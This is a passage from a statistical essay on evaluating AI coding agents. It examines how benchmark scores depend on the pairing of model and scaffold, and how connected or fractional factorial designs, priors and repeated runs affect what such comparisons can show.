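| SERA (trained another way) | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| SWE-Lego's gain over the base model | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |

An evaluator using mini-SWE-agent as the reference scaffold would conclude that SWE-Lego's training had worked extremely well, but with OpenCode as the reference, the same training would appear to have ruined the model. This is because SWE-Lego writes its tool requests in a format that OpenCode cannot parse, so most runs contained no action for the scaffold to carry out. SWE-Lego trails SERA by 27.4 points in OpenCode but leads it by 11.2 points in mini-SWE-agent.

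Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the extra training, because the base models' scores varied less between scaffolds. That is true in percentage points, but the base models also scored lower to begin with, and the proportional results are mixed. The base model Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The largest drop among the trained models was slightly smaller, at 69% (from 50.5 to 15.6, for Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1). The study's other base model lost only 44%, against 59% for the model trained from it. The study is good evidence that the effect of swapping the driver depends heavily on the scaffold, but weaker evidence than Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that training is the cause.

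In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers developed a scaffold and a model together. Three checkpoints (saved versions) of the model solved 34.7%, 24.7% and 36.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, when run in mini-SWE-agent. The checkpoint that scored 24.7% had been trained on recorded examples. In the scaffold developed with it, its score rose to 35.0%, and the number of tasks on which it stopped without submitting a repair fell from 155 to 64. From the mini-SWE-agent results alone, this checkpoint would have seemed much worse than the other two.

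A scaffold can also be tailored to the model it was built for. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a program built scaffolds for software security agents. Compared with each model's base scaffold, the one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Using it as a common scaffold would therefore have shifted the gap between those two models by almost 37 points. Gemma-4-31B gained more, 32.2 points, in the scaffold built for it.

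Most of these are small or specially trained models, and the objection may be weaker for the strongest ones. Epoch AI also thinks that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in each of three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A reference scaffold is a reasonable way to measure models like this. But the results still depend on the scaffold, so an evaluator who reports a model's lead should name the scaffold in the same sentence.

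### METR's swap in the other direction

METR chooses a scaffold for each new model rather than using a single reference scaffold. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff try the model on a small development set of tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. They then run the chosen system six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Using separate tasks prevents them from choosing a scaffold because of lucky results on the test set. However, two models may have different scaffolds, so the difference between their time horizons may reflect the whole systems rather than the models alone.

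It therefore matters whether METR's own scaffolds limit models' performance. In February 2026, METR tested this by swapping the scaffold once around each of two models.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Specialised product | Token budget in both | Resamples in which the product won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

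The last column comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples drawn with replacement from the results. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold won in about half of the samples. For GPT-5, Triframe won more often, but not often enough to rule out chance. Neither figure shows that the scaffolds are equally good, because very noisy data would also give a figure near 50%.

METR worried that the products might need more tokens than its own scaffolds. To check, it plotted each system's time horizon against the tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens. METR reran that system with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed, so the token budget was probably not holding Claude Code back.

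METR also looked for technical faults in tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold, and rescored some correct answers that had failed because of extra spaces or line breaks. It doesn't describe a similar search for faults that hurt ReAct or Triframe. Any bias from this would favour the products, which makes the finding that they did not beat METR's scaffolds more convincing.

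On the other hand, people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR also chose GPT-5 over GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. Finally, the preliminary measurements mentioned earlier suggest that METR compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds worked better for that model, so Opus 4.5 might have done better in Claude Code than in Triframe.

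The four systems are paired as if the company in the example had measured model 1 in scaffolds 1 and 2, and model 2 in scaffolds 3 and 4. Since the two models never ran in the same scaffold, we can't determine from these results which model is better or how model and scaffold interact.

Other scaffold swaps show why a result for one model may not carry over to another. Liu and Han found that with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on 445 SWE-bench tasks. The records suggest that one reason is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, but OpenCode does not. OpenCode had 34 runs end this way, and 33 of them failed. A model that writes shorter replies would rarely hit the limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

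Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail after each kind of swap. On the hard tasks, a scaffold swap changed a median of 13% of outcomes and a driver swap changed 26%. Rerunning the same system also changed 13%, so the effect of a scaffold swap is hard to interpret without a rerun for comparison.

Larger and more consistent gains are possible when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited the window to 20,480 tokens and compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first supplied the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it also helped three other models with no further tuning. Gains on four models are stronger evidence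 than a gain on one, but the result is conditional on the small window.

### Two small studies

Researchers sometimes swap the driver model to show that a fault comes from the scaffold. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents that search the web and write reports rely too much on what they read early in a run and prefer evidence that many sources repeat. To find out whether the model was responsible, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in one open-source agent, Salesforce Deep Research, on 20 queries.

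The patterns hardly changed. Zhan and colleagues' measure of late-stage error propagation fell from 43.4% to 42.7%, and their measure of how much the agent used early material rose from 38.9% to 39.4%. The correlation they use as a sign of the preference for repeated evidence fell from 0.515 to 0.496. They conclude that the patterns are characteristic of the agent's workflow, not the particular model.

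This conclusion goes further than a driver swap can support. The swap shows that GPT-4o and GPT-5 behave alike in this scaffold, but not that a different scaffold would change the behaviour. Both models come from OpenAI and may well share the same tendencies. Testing the conclusion would require swapping the scaffold, by running GPT-5 in a research agent that handles its sources differently. The ablation table also omits whether GPT-5 made fewer errors overall, so it could have greatly improved the agent without changing these patterns.

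Raj (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, tested all four combinations of two models and two setups. One setup was a plain chatbot and the other was a large scaffold for supervising graduate students. The scaffold filters lists of professors, computes risk scores from a formula, checks its own drafts and keeps an audit trail. In the main comparison, the scaffold ran with the small model GPT-4o-mini and the chatbot with the much stronger GPT-5. Ten raters gave the scaffold an average score of 4.08 out of 5 and the chatbot 1.23.

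That comparison changes the model and the scaffold at once, but in opposite directions. In the company's table, it corresponds to model 1 in scaffold 2 (60) against model 2 in scaffold 1 (55). The 5-point gap is the scaffold's average advantage of 15 minus the model's average advantage of 10. A win for the small model therefore suggests that the scaffold has a larger effect than the model, but it doesn't show how large either effect is. To measure both, Raj ran each model in each set-up on three kinds of request: matching a student with a supervisor, drawing up a research plan, and describing a student's risk of falling behind.

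| | Plain chatbot | Full scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73 | 4.07 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5 | 2.67 | 4.80 | 2.13 |
| Gain from GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.73 | |

On average, the scaffold adds 2.24 points and the stronger model adds 0.84. The difference of differences is only 0.21, so the effects are nearly additive. For these outputs, the order of changing the model and the scaffold would hardly affect the gain measured from each.

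But there were only twelve outputs, one for each system and request. Five raters scored each output, which reduces the effect of disagreements between raters but doesn't show how much a second output from the same system would differ. Raj says that the scaffold's matching result does not depend on the chat model, because a separate component ranks the professors. The raters still gave that result 4.60 with GPT-5 and 4.00 with GPT-4o-mini. If differences in wording or rating can produce a gap of 0.6 there, an interaction of 0.21 is very weak evidence that the scaffold's effect depends on the model.

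The scoring also explains part of the scaffold's large advantage. Raj designed the main study's six criteria around features of the scaffold, such as visible reasoning and self-correction, so that a stronger model could not win on prose alone. In the four-cell experiment, the raters saw random labels, but only the scaffold's research plans came with a review score and a verdict, so the raters could easily have guessed which plans were the scaffold's. The study supports a claim that this scaffold adds features its author values, but it is poor evidence that scaffolds in general matter more than models.

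### Running the swap live

Filling another cell costs money, so researchers may want to reuse recordings they already have. Developers of routers, which are programs that choose a model for each request, often record every model's answer to every question, then test a router by looking up the answers from the models it chooses. This works for single questions because the question is the same whichever model answers it.

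An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Suppose model 1 edits a file at step 10, and the scaffold runs the tests at step 11. If model 2 takes over at step 10 and edits a different file, the recorded test output no longer applies, because it came from code with model 1's edit.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly recordings go out of date, using mini-SWE-agent with the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. After one model had run a SWE-bench task to the end, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it had been 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue from there. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. The rebuilding was almost perfect, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same status code.

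| Switch | Point of the switch | Recording still valid after a switch | Recording still valid in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

The last two columns give the share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the new run first departed from the recording. After an early switch, at least 92% of what an evaluator would score never happened in the new run. The controls are needed because a model does not always repeat itself, even at temperature zero. The small model departed from its own recording in over 90% of the controls, and the large one in about half.

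Gonuguntla also tested whether recordings could at least predict the final result. The simplest method predicts that a switch to model 2 will succeed on a task if model 2 succeeded on it alone. These predictions matched the live outcome at least 96.6% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The method was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the live run was a success. It missed three successes and predicted two that did not occur. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

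With only five cases, and models that solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, the experiment cannot show how badly this method would do with strong agents. The finding about invalid steps is more reliable because it does not depend on whether the task is solved.

A complete recording is still usable for the combination of model and scaffold that produced it. If model 2 has worked through all the tasks from the start in scaffold 1, its score can serve as one side of a driver swap, provided that the version and settings match. But a researcher can't use parts of that recording as a substitute for running a different system.

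Recordings of each model working alone can miss gains from combining models. In an experiment with stronger models, the SWE-bench team let mini-SWE-agent choose at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. On 50 tasks, the mixture solved 39, while GPT-5 alone solved 32 and Sonnet 4 alone solved 33. When the team alternated the two models on all 500 tasks, the mixture solved 333, again more than either model alone. Other mixtures, such as GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than their stronger member. The separate recordings of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 could not have shown the gain from mixing them, because in those runs neither model continues the other's unfinished repair.

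## What can be estimated when some pairs were never run

Most published results for agents cover only some pairs of model and scaffold. A company tests its model in its own scaffold and perhaps one other, while a benchmark team tests many models in a reference scaffold. Researchers can still estimate the main effects of models and scaffolds from these results, but only if the tested pairs are linked through shared models and scaffolds and the interactions are small.

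The grid below uses invented numbers for three models and three scaffolds. Each entry is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over enough runs that noise between runs is negligible.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Model B | 40 | 62 | 35 |
| Model C | 65 | 75 | 60 |

Eight of the nine scores follow an additive pattern. Relative to scaffold 1, scaffold 2 adds 10 points and scaffold 3 subtracts 5. Relative to model A, model B subtracts 10 points and model C adds 15. The exception is model B in scaffold 2 (cell B2), which scores 62 instead of 50. A researcher who has filled only some of the cells does not know that the scores follow this pattern or that B2 departs from it.

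### Chains of shared scaffolds

A graph can show what can be estimated from a partly filled grid. It has a point for each model, a point for each scaffold, and a line joining the model and scaffold of each cell that somebody ran. If three companies each test only their own model in their own scaffold, they fill only the diagonal cells A1, B2 and C3, and the graph has three lines that share no points.

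These three cells don't determine which model is best. If model A's effect were 20 points higher and scaffold 1's were 20 points lower, the predicted score for A1 would still be 50. No other filled cell involves model A or scaffold 1, so the other predictions would not change either.

Now suppose researchers ran A1, A2, B2, B3 and C3. Models A and C never shared a scaffold, but B links them because it shared scaffold 2 with A and scaffold 3 with C. Model A trails B by 2 points in scaffold 2, and B trails C by 25 in scaffold 3. If model and scaffold effects add, A trails C by 27 points.

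A grid is connected if chains like this join every model and scaffold to all the others. *Connectedness and optimality in multidimensional designs* (1975), a Virginia Tech thesis, credits the chain definition of connectedness to Bose (1947). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies this definition to agent leaderboards. It proves that if the grid is connected and models and scaffolds don't interact, the data determine the difference between any two models and between any two scaffolds.

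The proof extends the 20-point trick. Suppose we raise one model's effect by 20 but keep the predicted score of every filled cell the same. Every scaffold that ran the model must then drop by 20, every other model run in those scaffolds must rise by 20, and so on along the chains. In a connected grid, the change reaches every model, so they all rise by 20 and the differences between them stay the same. If the grid is disconnected, only the models in one piece rise, which changes the differences between them and the models in other pieces.

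METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with commercial products is a disconnected grid, because two scaffolds ran Claude Opus 4.5, two others ran GPT-5, and none ran both models.

You can check a small grid for connectedness by hand. The Government of British Columbia's *Incomplete Block Designs* (1996), a pamphlet for forestry researchers, gives a test from a textbook by Searle. The filled cells must all lie on a continuous line of horizontal and vertical segments that turns only in filled cells. A grid with only its diagonal filled fails because no two filled cells share a row or column.

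Software can check larger grids. The guide *introduction to the connected package* gives an example from animal breeding in which herds H1 and H3 share no genotype with herds H2 and H4, so an analyst cannot estimate all the herd effects. The Encyclopedia of Design Theory's *Estimation and variance in block designs* states that a design is connected exactly when the column space of its information matrix contains every contrast. A contrast is a weighted sum of effects whose weights add up to zero, such as the difference between two models.

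### Counting parameters and checks

An additive fit of $M$ models and $S$ scaffolds has one grand mean, $M$ model effects and $S$ scaffold effects. Since each set of effects sums to zero, the last effect in each set follows from the others. That leaves

$$1 + (M - 1) + (S - 1) = M + S - 1$$

parameters to estimate. Each filled cell supplies one equation. If the grid is connected and has $n$ filled cells, the fit uses up $M + S - 1$ of the equations, and the other $n - (M + S - 1)$ are independent checks on whether the effects really add. If the grid is in $k$ pieces, the data determine only $M + S - k$ quantities, and the number of checks is $n - (M + S - k)$.

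| Cells run | Filled cells | Pieces | Quantities determined | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (A1, B2, C3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All of row A and column 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| All of row A and column 1, plus B2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All nine | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The three diagonal cells (A1, B2 and C3) determine only the scores of their own systems. An additive fit has five parameters, so it needs at least two more cells. The Virginia Tech thesis gives the general rule: the number of cells to add is the number of parameters minus the rank of the existing design. Two cells are enough only if they link all three systems through shared models or scaffolds. Adding A2 and A3 would work, but adding A2 and B1 would not, because model C and scaffold 3 would still appear only with each other.

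With row A and column 1 filled, all three models have a score in scaffold 1, and all three scaffolds have a score with model A. In scaffold 1, model B scores 10 points below A, and C scores 15 points above A. With model A, scaffold 2 scores 10 points above scaffold 1, and scaffold 3 scores 5 points below scaffold 1. These differences are correct for the additive pattern, and the researcher has run only five of the nine systems to find them.

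But the researcher can't use these five scores to test whether the effects add or interact, because the additive model has five unknowns and fits the scores exactly whatever they are. If B1 had been 5 instead of 40, the fit would still have been perfect, but the estimate for model B would have been much lower.

Running B2 as well gives the researcher one check on whether the effects add. Scaffold 2 adds 10 points to model A's score but 22 to model B's, so the effects depart from additivity by 12 points. The researcher still cannot tell which cell is responsible. B2 or A1 could be 12 points too high for an additive pattern, or A2 or B1 could be 12 points too low. With one run per cell, noise could also explain some or all of the 12 points.

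The check also covers only part of the grid, because it requires a chain of filled cells that closes into a loop, here from model A to scaffold 1 to model B to scaffold 2 and back to model A. Model C and scaffold 3 each appear in only one filled cell, so neither is in a loop. The additive fit would match both of their scores exactly even if model C had a large interaction with scaffold 1.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) finds the part of a leaderboard where checks are possible by repeatedly discarding runs whose model was tried in only one scaffold or whose scaffold was tried with only one model, until no such runs are left. The remaining runs form the connected core. In the six-cell grid, model C and scaffold 3 drop out, and the core is the two-by-two block of models A and B in scaffolds 1 and 2. In the five-cell grid of row A and column 1, models B and C drop out. This leaves every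 scaffold with only model A, so the remaining runs are discarded too and there is no core.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the core is connected. It would keep two separate two-by-two blocks, for example, and an analyst couldn't compare models in one block with models in the other. The analyst therefore also needs to check the core for separate pieces.

### Predicting an empty cell

A buyer may want to know how a model would do in a scaffold that nobody has tried it in. The additive prediction for model $m$ in scaffold $h$ is the sum of the estimated effects:

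$$\hat{y}_{mh} = \hat{\mu} + \hat{\alpha}_m + \hat{\beta}_h.$$

With only row A and column 1 filled, B2 can be predicted by taking model B's score in scaffold 1 and adding the change in model A's score from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2: 40 + (60 − 50) = 50. The same method predicts 65 + (45 − 50) = 60 for C3. C3's true score is 60, but B2's is 62, which is 12 points above the prediction. The error comes from an interaction that can't be detected from the five filled scores, and before running the two systems the researcher would have had no reason to trust one prediction more than the other.

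A hidden interaction can also distort estimates for models and scaffolds that are not involved in it. Suppose the researcher adds B2 and refits the six cells by least squares. The fit spreads the 12-point discrepancy evenly, missing A1, A2, B1 and B2 by 3 points each. Because it now puts A1 at 47 instead of 50, the prediction for C3 rises from the correct value of 60 to 63.

The same happened in the chain from A to C, where the estimated gap was 27 points. Model A trails C by only 15 points in every scaffold. The other 12 points come from model B's good fit with scaffold 2, which affects the estimate because the chain compares A and C through B.

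Longer chains are also noisier. If each score has run noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models in a shared scaffold has a standard deviation of 2.8. A chain through one intermediate model uses four scores instead of two, which raises the standard deviation to 4.0. The Government of British Columbia therefore recommends that a design not only be connected but also have each pair of treatments meet in almost the same number of blocks (here, each pair of models in almost the same number of scaffolds), so that all the comparisons have similar margins of error.

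The pamphlet's method also assumes that the interaction between treatments and blocks is negligible. That is often reasonable in forestry, where a block is a group of similar plots and the researcher is not interested in how the blocks differ. But scaffolds differ by design, and some models cannot produce tool requests that a given scaffold can read, as SWE-Lego's collapse in OpenCode showed.

The margin of error for an empty cell has to allow for the cell's own unknown interaction. Bulut does this by adding the estimated variance of the interactions to the uncertainty in the two main effects. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, predictions for untested pairs were off by about 5 points on average when interactions were small and by 14 or 15 when they were large. A grid with no checks cannot be used to estimate the variance of the interactions, so its margin of error has to rest on an assumption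 or on data from elsewhere.

Predictions also depend on the scale on which the effects add. Suppose that a scaffold raises one model's success rate from 50% to 60%. Adding the same 10 points to a model that solves 95% of the tasks would give an impossible 105%. Both Bulut and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* avoid this by adding effects to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of solving a task. The rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and the same effect would take a model from 90% to about 93%. These unequal gains are an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds, so anyone who claims that effects add should state the scale.

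### Gaps chosen in advance

The gaps in leaderboards are unplanned, whereas in a fractional factorial design the researcher decides which systems to leave out before running any. NIST's *Blocking of full factorial designs*, from its engineering statistics handbook, quotes a definition of such a design as an "adequately chosen fraction" of the full set of combinations. With a well-chosen fraction, the researcher knows in advance which effects the results will mix together.

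Suppose a team wants to measure the effects of three changes to an agent: a new driver model, a memory that stores notes from earlier steps, and a verifier that checks the work before the agent submits it. Each change is either absent or present, so a full factorial design has eight systems. The team can run only four, shown in bold. As before, the scores are invented percentages, and run noise is negligible.

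| Memory | Verifier | Old driver | New driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 40 | **50** |
| On | Off | **45** | 55 |
| Off | On | **45** | 55 |
| On | On | 62 | **72** |

The new driver adds 10 points in every row. Memory and the verifier each add 5 points alone but 22 together, perhaps because the verifier catches errors caused by outdated notes.

The team's four systems are well balanced. Two have each driver, two have memory and two have a verifier. To estimate the driver's effect, the team subtracts the average score with the old driver from the average with the new one:

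$$\frac{50 + 72}{2} - \frac{45 + 45}{2} = 61 - 45 = 16.$$

The correct answer is 10. The other 6 points come from the interaction between memory and the verifier. Memory adds 5 points without the verifier and 17 with it. In designs with two settings per factor, the interaction is by convention half the difference between those two effects, (17 − 5) / 2 = 6. The team would have credited the new driver with these 6 points even if it had been no better than the old one.

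The error follows from the choice of cells. If we code the new driver, memory on and verifier on as +1, and their alternatives as −1, the driver's value equals memory's value times the verifier's in all four systems the team ran. The new driver was run only with both components on or both off, and the old driver only with exactly one on. The driver's effect and the memory-by-verifier interaction are therefore calculated from the same sum, and the result is the driver's effect plus the interaction.

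Statisticians call two effects aliases when a design mixes them in this way. If D, M and V stand for the driver, memory and verifier, the design follows the rule D = MV. Any column times itself is all +1s, so multiplying both sides by D gives I = DMV, where I is a column of +1s. Multiplying this defining relation by M or V gives the other aliases, M = DV and V = DM. The driver does not interact with either component here, so the team's estimates of 11 points each for memory and the verifier are correct.

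NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* works through the same design with three unnamed factors and calls the assumption behind it "sparsity of effects". The estimate for a factor is usable if the interaction mixed into it is small by comparison. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, think it is usually too strong to say that an experimenter assumes the interaction is small. They prefer to treat this as a tentative possibility and check it as the evidence comes in.

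The team can check this by running the other half, its four remaining systems. In these, the new driver averages 55 and the old one 51, a difference of 4. This equals 10 − 6 because the interaction now enters with a minus sign. Averaging the first half's 16 with this 4 gives the driver's true effect, 10, and half the difference between them gives the interaction, 6.

An example in NIST's handbook shows how far off the estimates from a half fraction can be. It uses eight made-up measurements for three factors. For factor 1, four of the runs give an effect of 8, close to the 8.5 from all eight. For factor 2, the same four runs give 16, while all eight give 1.5. NIST says the other four runs would have produced similar estimates, but for factor 2 they give −13.

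A half fraction can still be a good way to screen for the changes that matter. If one of the three factors has no effect, alone or in combination, the four systems form a full factorial design in the other two. For example, if the verifier did nothing, the team would have run each driver once with memory and once without.

The half fraction forms a disconnected grid of models and scaffolds. Each row of the table is one scaffold, and no row has two bold entries, so the two drivers never ran in the same scaffold. The team can still estimate the driver's effect because it describes the four scaffolds by just two components and assumes that the effects of those components add. Scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex differ in dozens of ways, and nobody has a short list of components to put in such a formula for them.

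### Resolution

With more factors, a researcher can choose fractions that keep the most important effects apart. Box and Hunter introduced resolution, written as a Roman numeral, to grade how well a fraction does this. A design of resolution $R$ never mixes an effect of $p$ factors with an effect of fewer than $R - p$ factors.

| Resolution | A main effect may be mixed with | A two-factor interaction may be mixed with | Example |
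|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects and other two-factor interactions | 3 factors in 4 systems instead of 8 |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | 4 factors in 8 systems instead of 16 |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 5 factors in 16 systems instead of 32 |

The standard designs are regular fractions, which follow an exact multiplication rule. Their resolution is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. The team's relation, I = DMV, has a single three-letter term, so its design has resolution III. *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015) describes how several researchers have extended the letter count to fractions that do not follow such a rule.

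Higher-resolution designs are safer because interactions among many factors tend to be small. Box and Hunter's example with four factors in eight runs has resolution IV, so it mixes the main effect of factor 1 with the interaction of the other three. One half of the full design estimates that main effect as 5.4 and the other half as 5.8. The interaction is half the difference, only −0.2, so either half would have been good enough for estimating the main effect.

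Higher resolution requires more runs. According to NIST, seven factors need 8 runs at resolution III and 16 at resolution IV. Eleven factors need 16 runs at resolution III, 32 at IV and 128 at V, compared with 2,048 for a full design.

Resolution IV may not be enough for agents, because researchers often want to know how the driver interacts with a scaffold component. A resolution V design would separate that interaction from other two-factor interactions, but a design with fewer runs can work if the driver is the main concern. NIST describes a resolution IV design for eight factors in 32 runs in which 13 of the 28 two-factor interactions are clear of all the others, including every one that involves factor 1 or factor 2. A researcher could make the driver factor 1 and measure how it interacts with each of seven scaffold components, using 32 systems instead of 256.

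Accidental gaps offer no such guarantee. An analyst can work out afterwards what an estimate mixes together, but by then the mixture may be an awkward one. In the chain from A to C, for instance, the estimated difference between the two models is really

$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_C) + \gamma_{A2} - \gamma_{B2} + \gamma_{B3} - \gamma_{C3}.$$

Which cells are filled may also depend on their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that developers submit models to leaderboards selectively. Suppose model B's developer tries it in all three scaffolds but publishes only its score of 62 from scaffold 2, while someone else has published model A's scores in all three. B appears to be 2 points better than A, although it is 10 points worse in the other two scaffolds. The grid is connected, but the estimate is misleading because the developer filled only the cell where the interaction most favored B.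 Researchers can avoid this by fixing the cells in advance and publishing every result.

### Numbers supplied by a prior

Statistical software can produce separate estimates of model and scaffold effects even when the grid is disconnected, by treating the effects as random. As a prior, the analyst assumes that the model effects come from a bell curve centred on zero and that the scaffold effects come from another. The software then computes estimates that both fit the scores and are plausible under those curves.

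Suppose that a system scores 12 points above the average, and that its model and scaffold appear nowhere else in the grid. Leaving aside interaction and noise, the score shows only that $\alpha + \beta = 12$. If $\sigma_\alpha$ and $\sigma_\beta$ are the standard deviations of the two curves, the best estimate of the model's effect is

$$\hat{\alpha} = 12 \times \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2},$$

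and the scaffold gets the rest. The split depends entirely on how much the analyst expects models and scaffolds to vary.

| Assumed spread of models | Assumed spread of scaffolds | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

All three splits fit the score perfectly, so more runs of the same system would not favour any of them.

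The software usually estimates the spreads from the rest of the grid, relying largely on models that ran in several scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models. If models vary more than scaffolds there, it is reasonable to guess that most of the credit belongs to the model, but that guess is not evidence about this particular model. Standard versions of the method also assume that model and scaffold effects are independent. A company with good engineers may well build both a strong model and a strong scaffold, which would make the estimated spreads unreliable too.

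Bulut found that many runs on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard use a model and a scaffold, neither of which appears in any other run. For those runs, Bulut writes, the split between the model's effect and the scaffold's effect is "set mostly by the random-effects prior, not by the data".

The margin of error helps show when an estimate depends mostly on prior assumptions. In the first row of the table, the scaffold's effect is 2.4 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The analyst had assumed a standard deviation of 5 before seeing any scores, so the data added almost nothing about the scaffold, which a reader couldn't tell from the 2.4 alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* separates the questions of whether chains join the models and scaffolds, whether the pattern of filled cells can distinguish the sources of variation, and whether there are enough data to measure each source precisely.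 It uses margins of error and refits with different priors to answer the third question, because the software returns an estimate whether or not there are enough data.

Priors are more useful in a connected grid with noisy scores, where they pull a model's estimated effect back towards the average if one lucky run has inflated it. In a disconnected grid, a single new run may help more than any prior. If the company in the example ran its model in a scaffold that other models had already used, that run would connect the model to the rest of the grid, and the model's effect could be estimated from a measured comparison.

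## What a single run per system can show

A new run can connect a model to the rest of a grid, but it is only one draw from the scores the system could have produced. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers run an agent exactly once per task. Each cell's score then contains the interaction and the run noise only as a sum, $\gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh}$. Filling the whole grid doesn't separate them, because every check on whether the scaffold and model effects add contains both terms. A second run of the same system helps because the noise changes while the interaction stays the same.

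### Three models in four scaffolds

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench. Each of the twelve systems attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
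| react | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Changing the scaffold flag changed GPT-4o's score by four tasks, or 0.267. It also changed the ranking of the models, since GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the act scaffold but came last in react.

Sonnet did better in the best scaffold than in the worst on four tasks and worse on one. The counts were five and two for Haiku, and six and two for GPT-4o. Under a sign test, the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least this uneven is 38% for Sonnet, 45% for Haiku and 29% for GPT-4o. None is close to the usual 5% threshold.

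The researchers then reran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold with the same settings, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, raising the cell's success rate by 0.133. That two-task change is larger than any residual left after subtracting the main effects of scaffold and model, which is at most three quarters of a task. The largest residuals are in the few-shot row, where Sonnet's lead over Haiku is widest. The table therefore contains no evidence of an interaction between scaffold and model, even though the ranking changes from row to row.

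The paper also reports that the scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance in the outcomes and the model for 0.8%, and uses these figures only to rank the two factors. Even that ranking is weakly supported, because the model's share is smaller than chance alone would give. If the 180 outcomes were shuffled at random, the four scaffolds would account for 1.7% of the variance on average and the three models for 1.1%.

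### Pairing the results by task

McNemar's test uses which tasks each system solved, information that a table of scores leaves out. It ignores the tasks that both systems solved or both failed, and tests whether the remaining tasks are split between the systems more unevenly than coin flips would likely produce. The sign tests on τ-bench are the exact form of McNemar's test.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tested an agent that revises parts of its own scaffold while the model stays fixed. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a GPT model solved 29 with a control version, in which the added controller did nothing, and 34 with the full set of mechanisms. The gain is 9.6 percentage points. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gain is

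$$\sqrt{\frac{0.654 \times 0.346}{52} + \frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{52}} \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 points. The gain is about one standard error, and two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 31% of the time.

Paired results could strengthen this evidence, depending on how many tasks the full version gained and lost. Every row below fits the totals of 29 and 34.

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Two-sided p-value |
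|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 23 | 18 | 0.53 |

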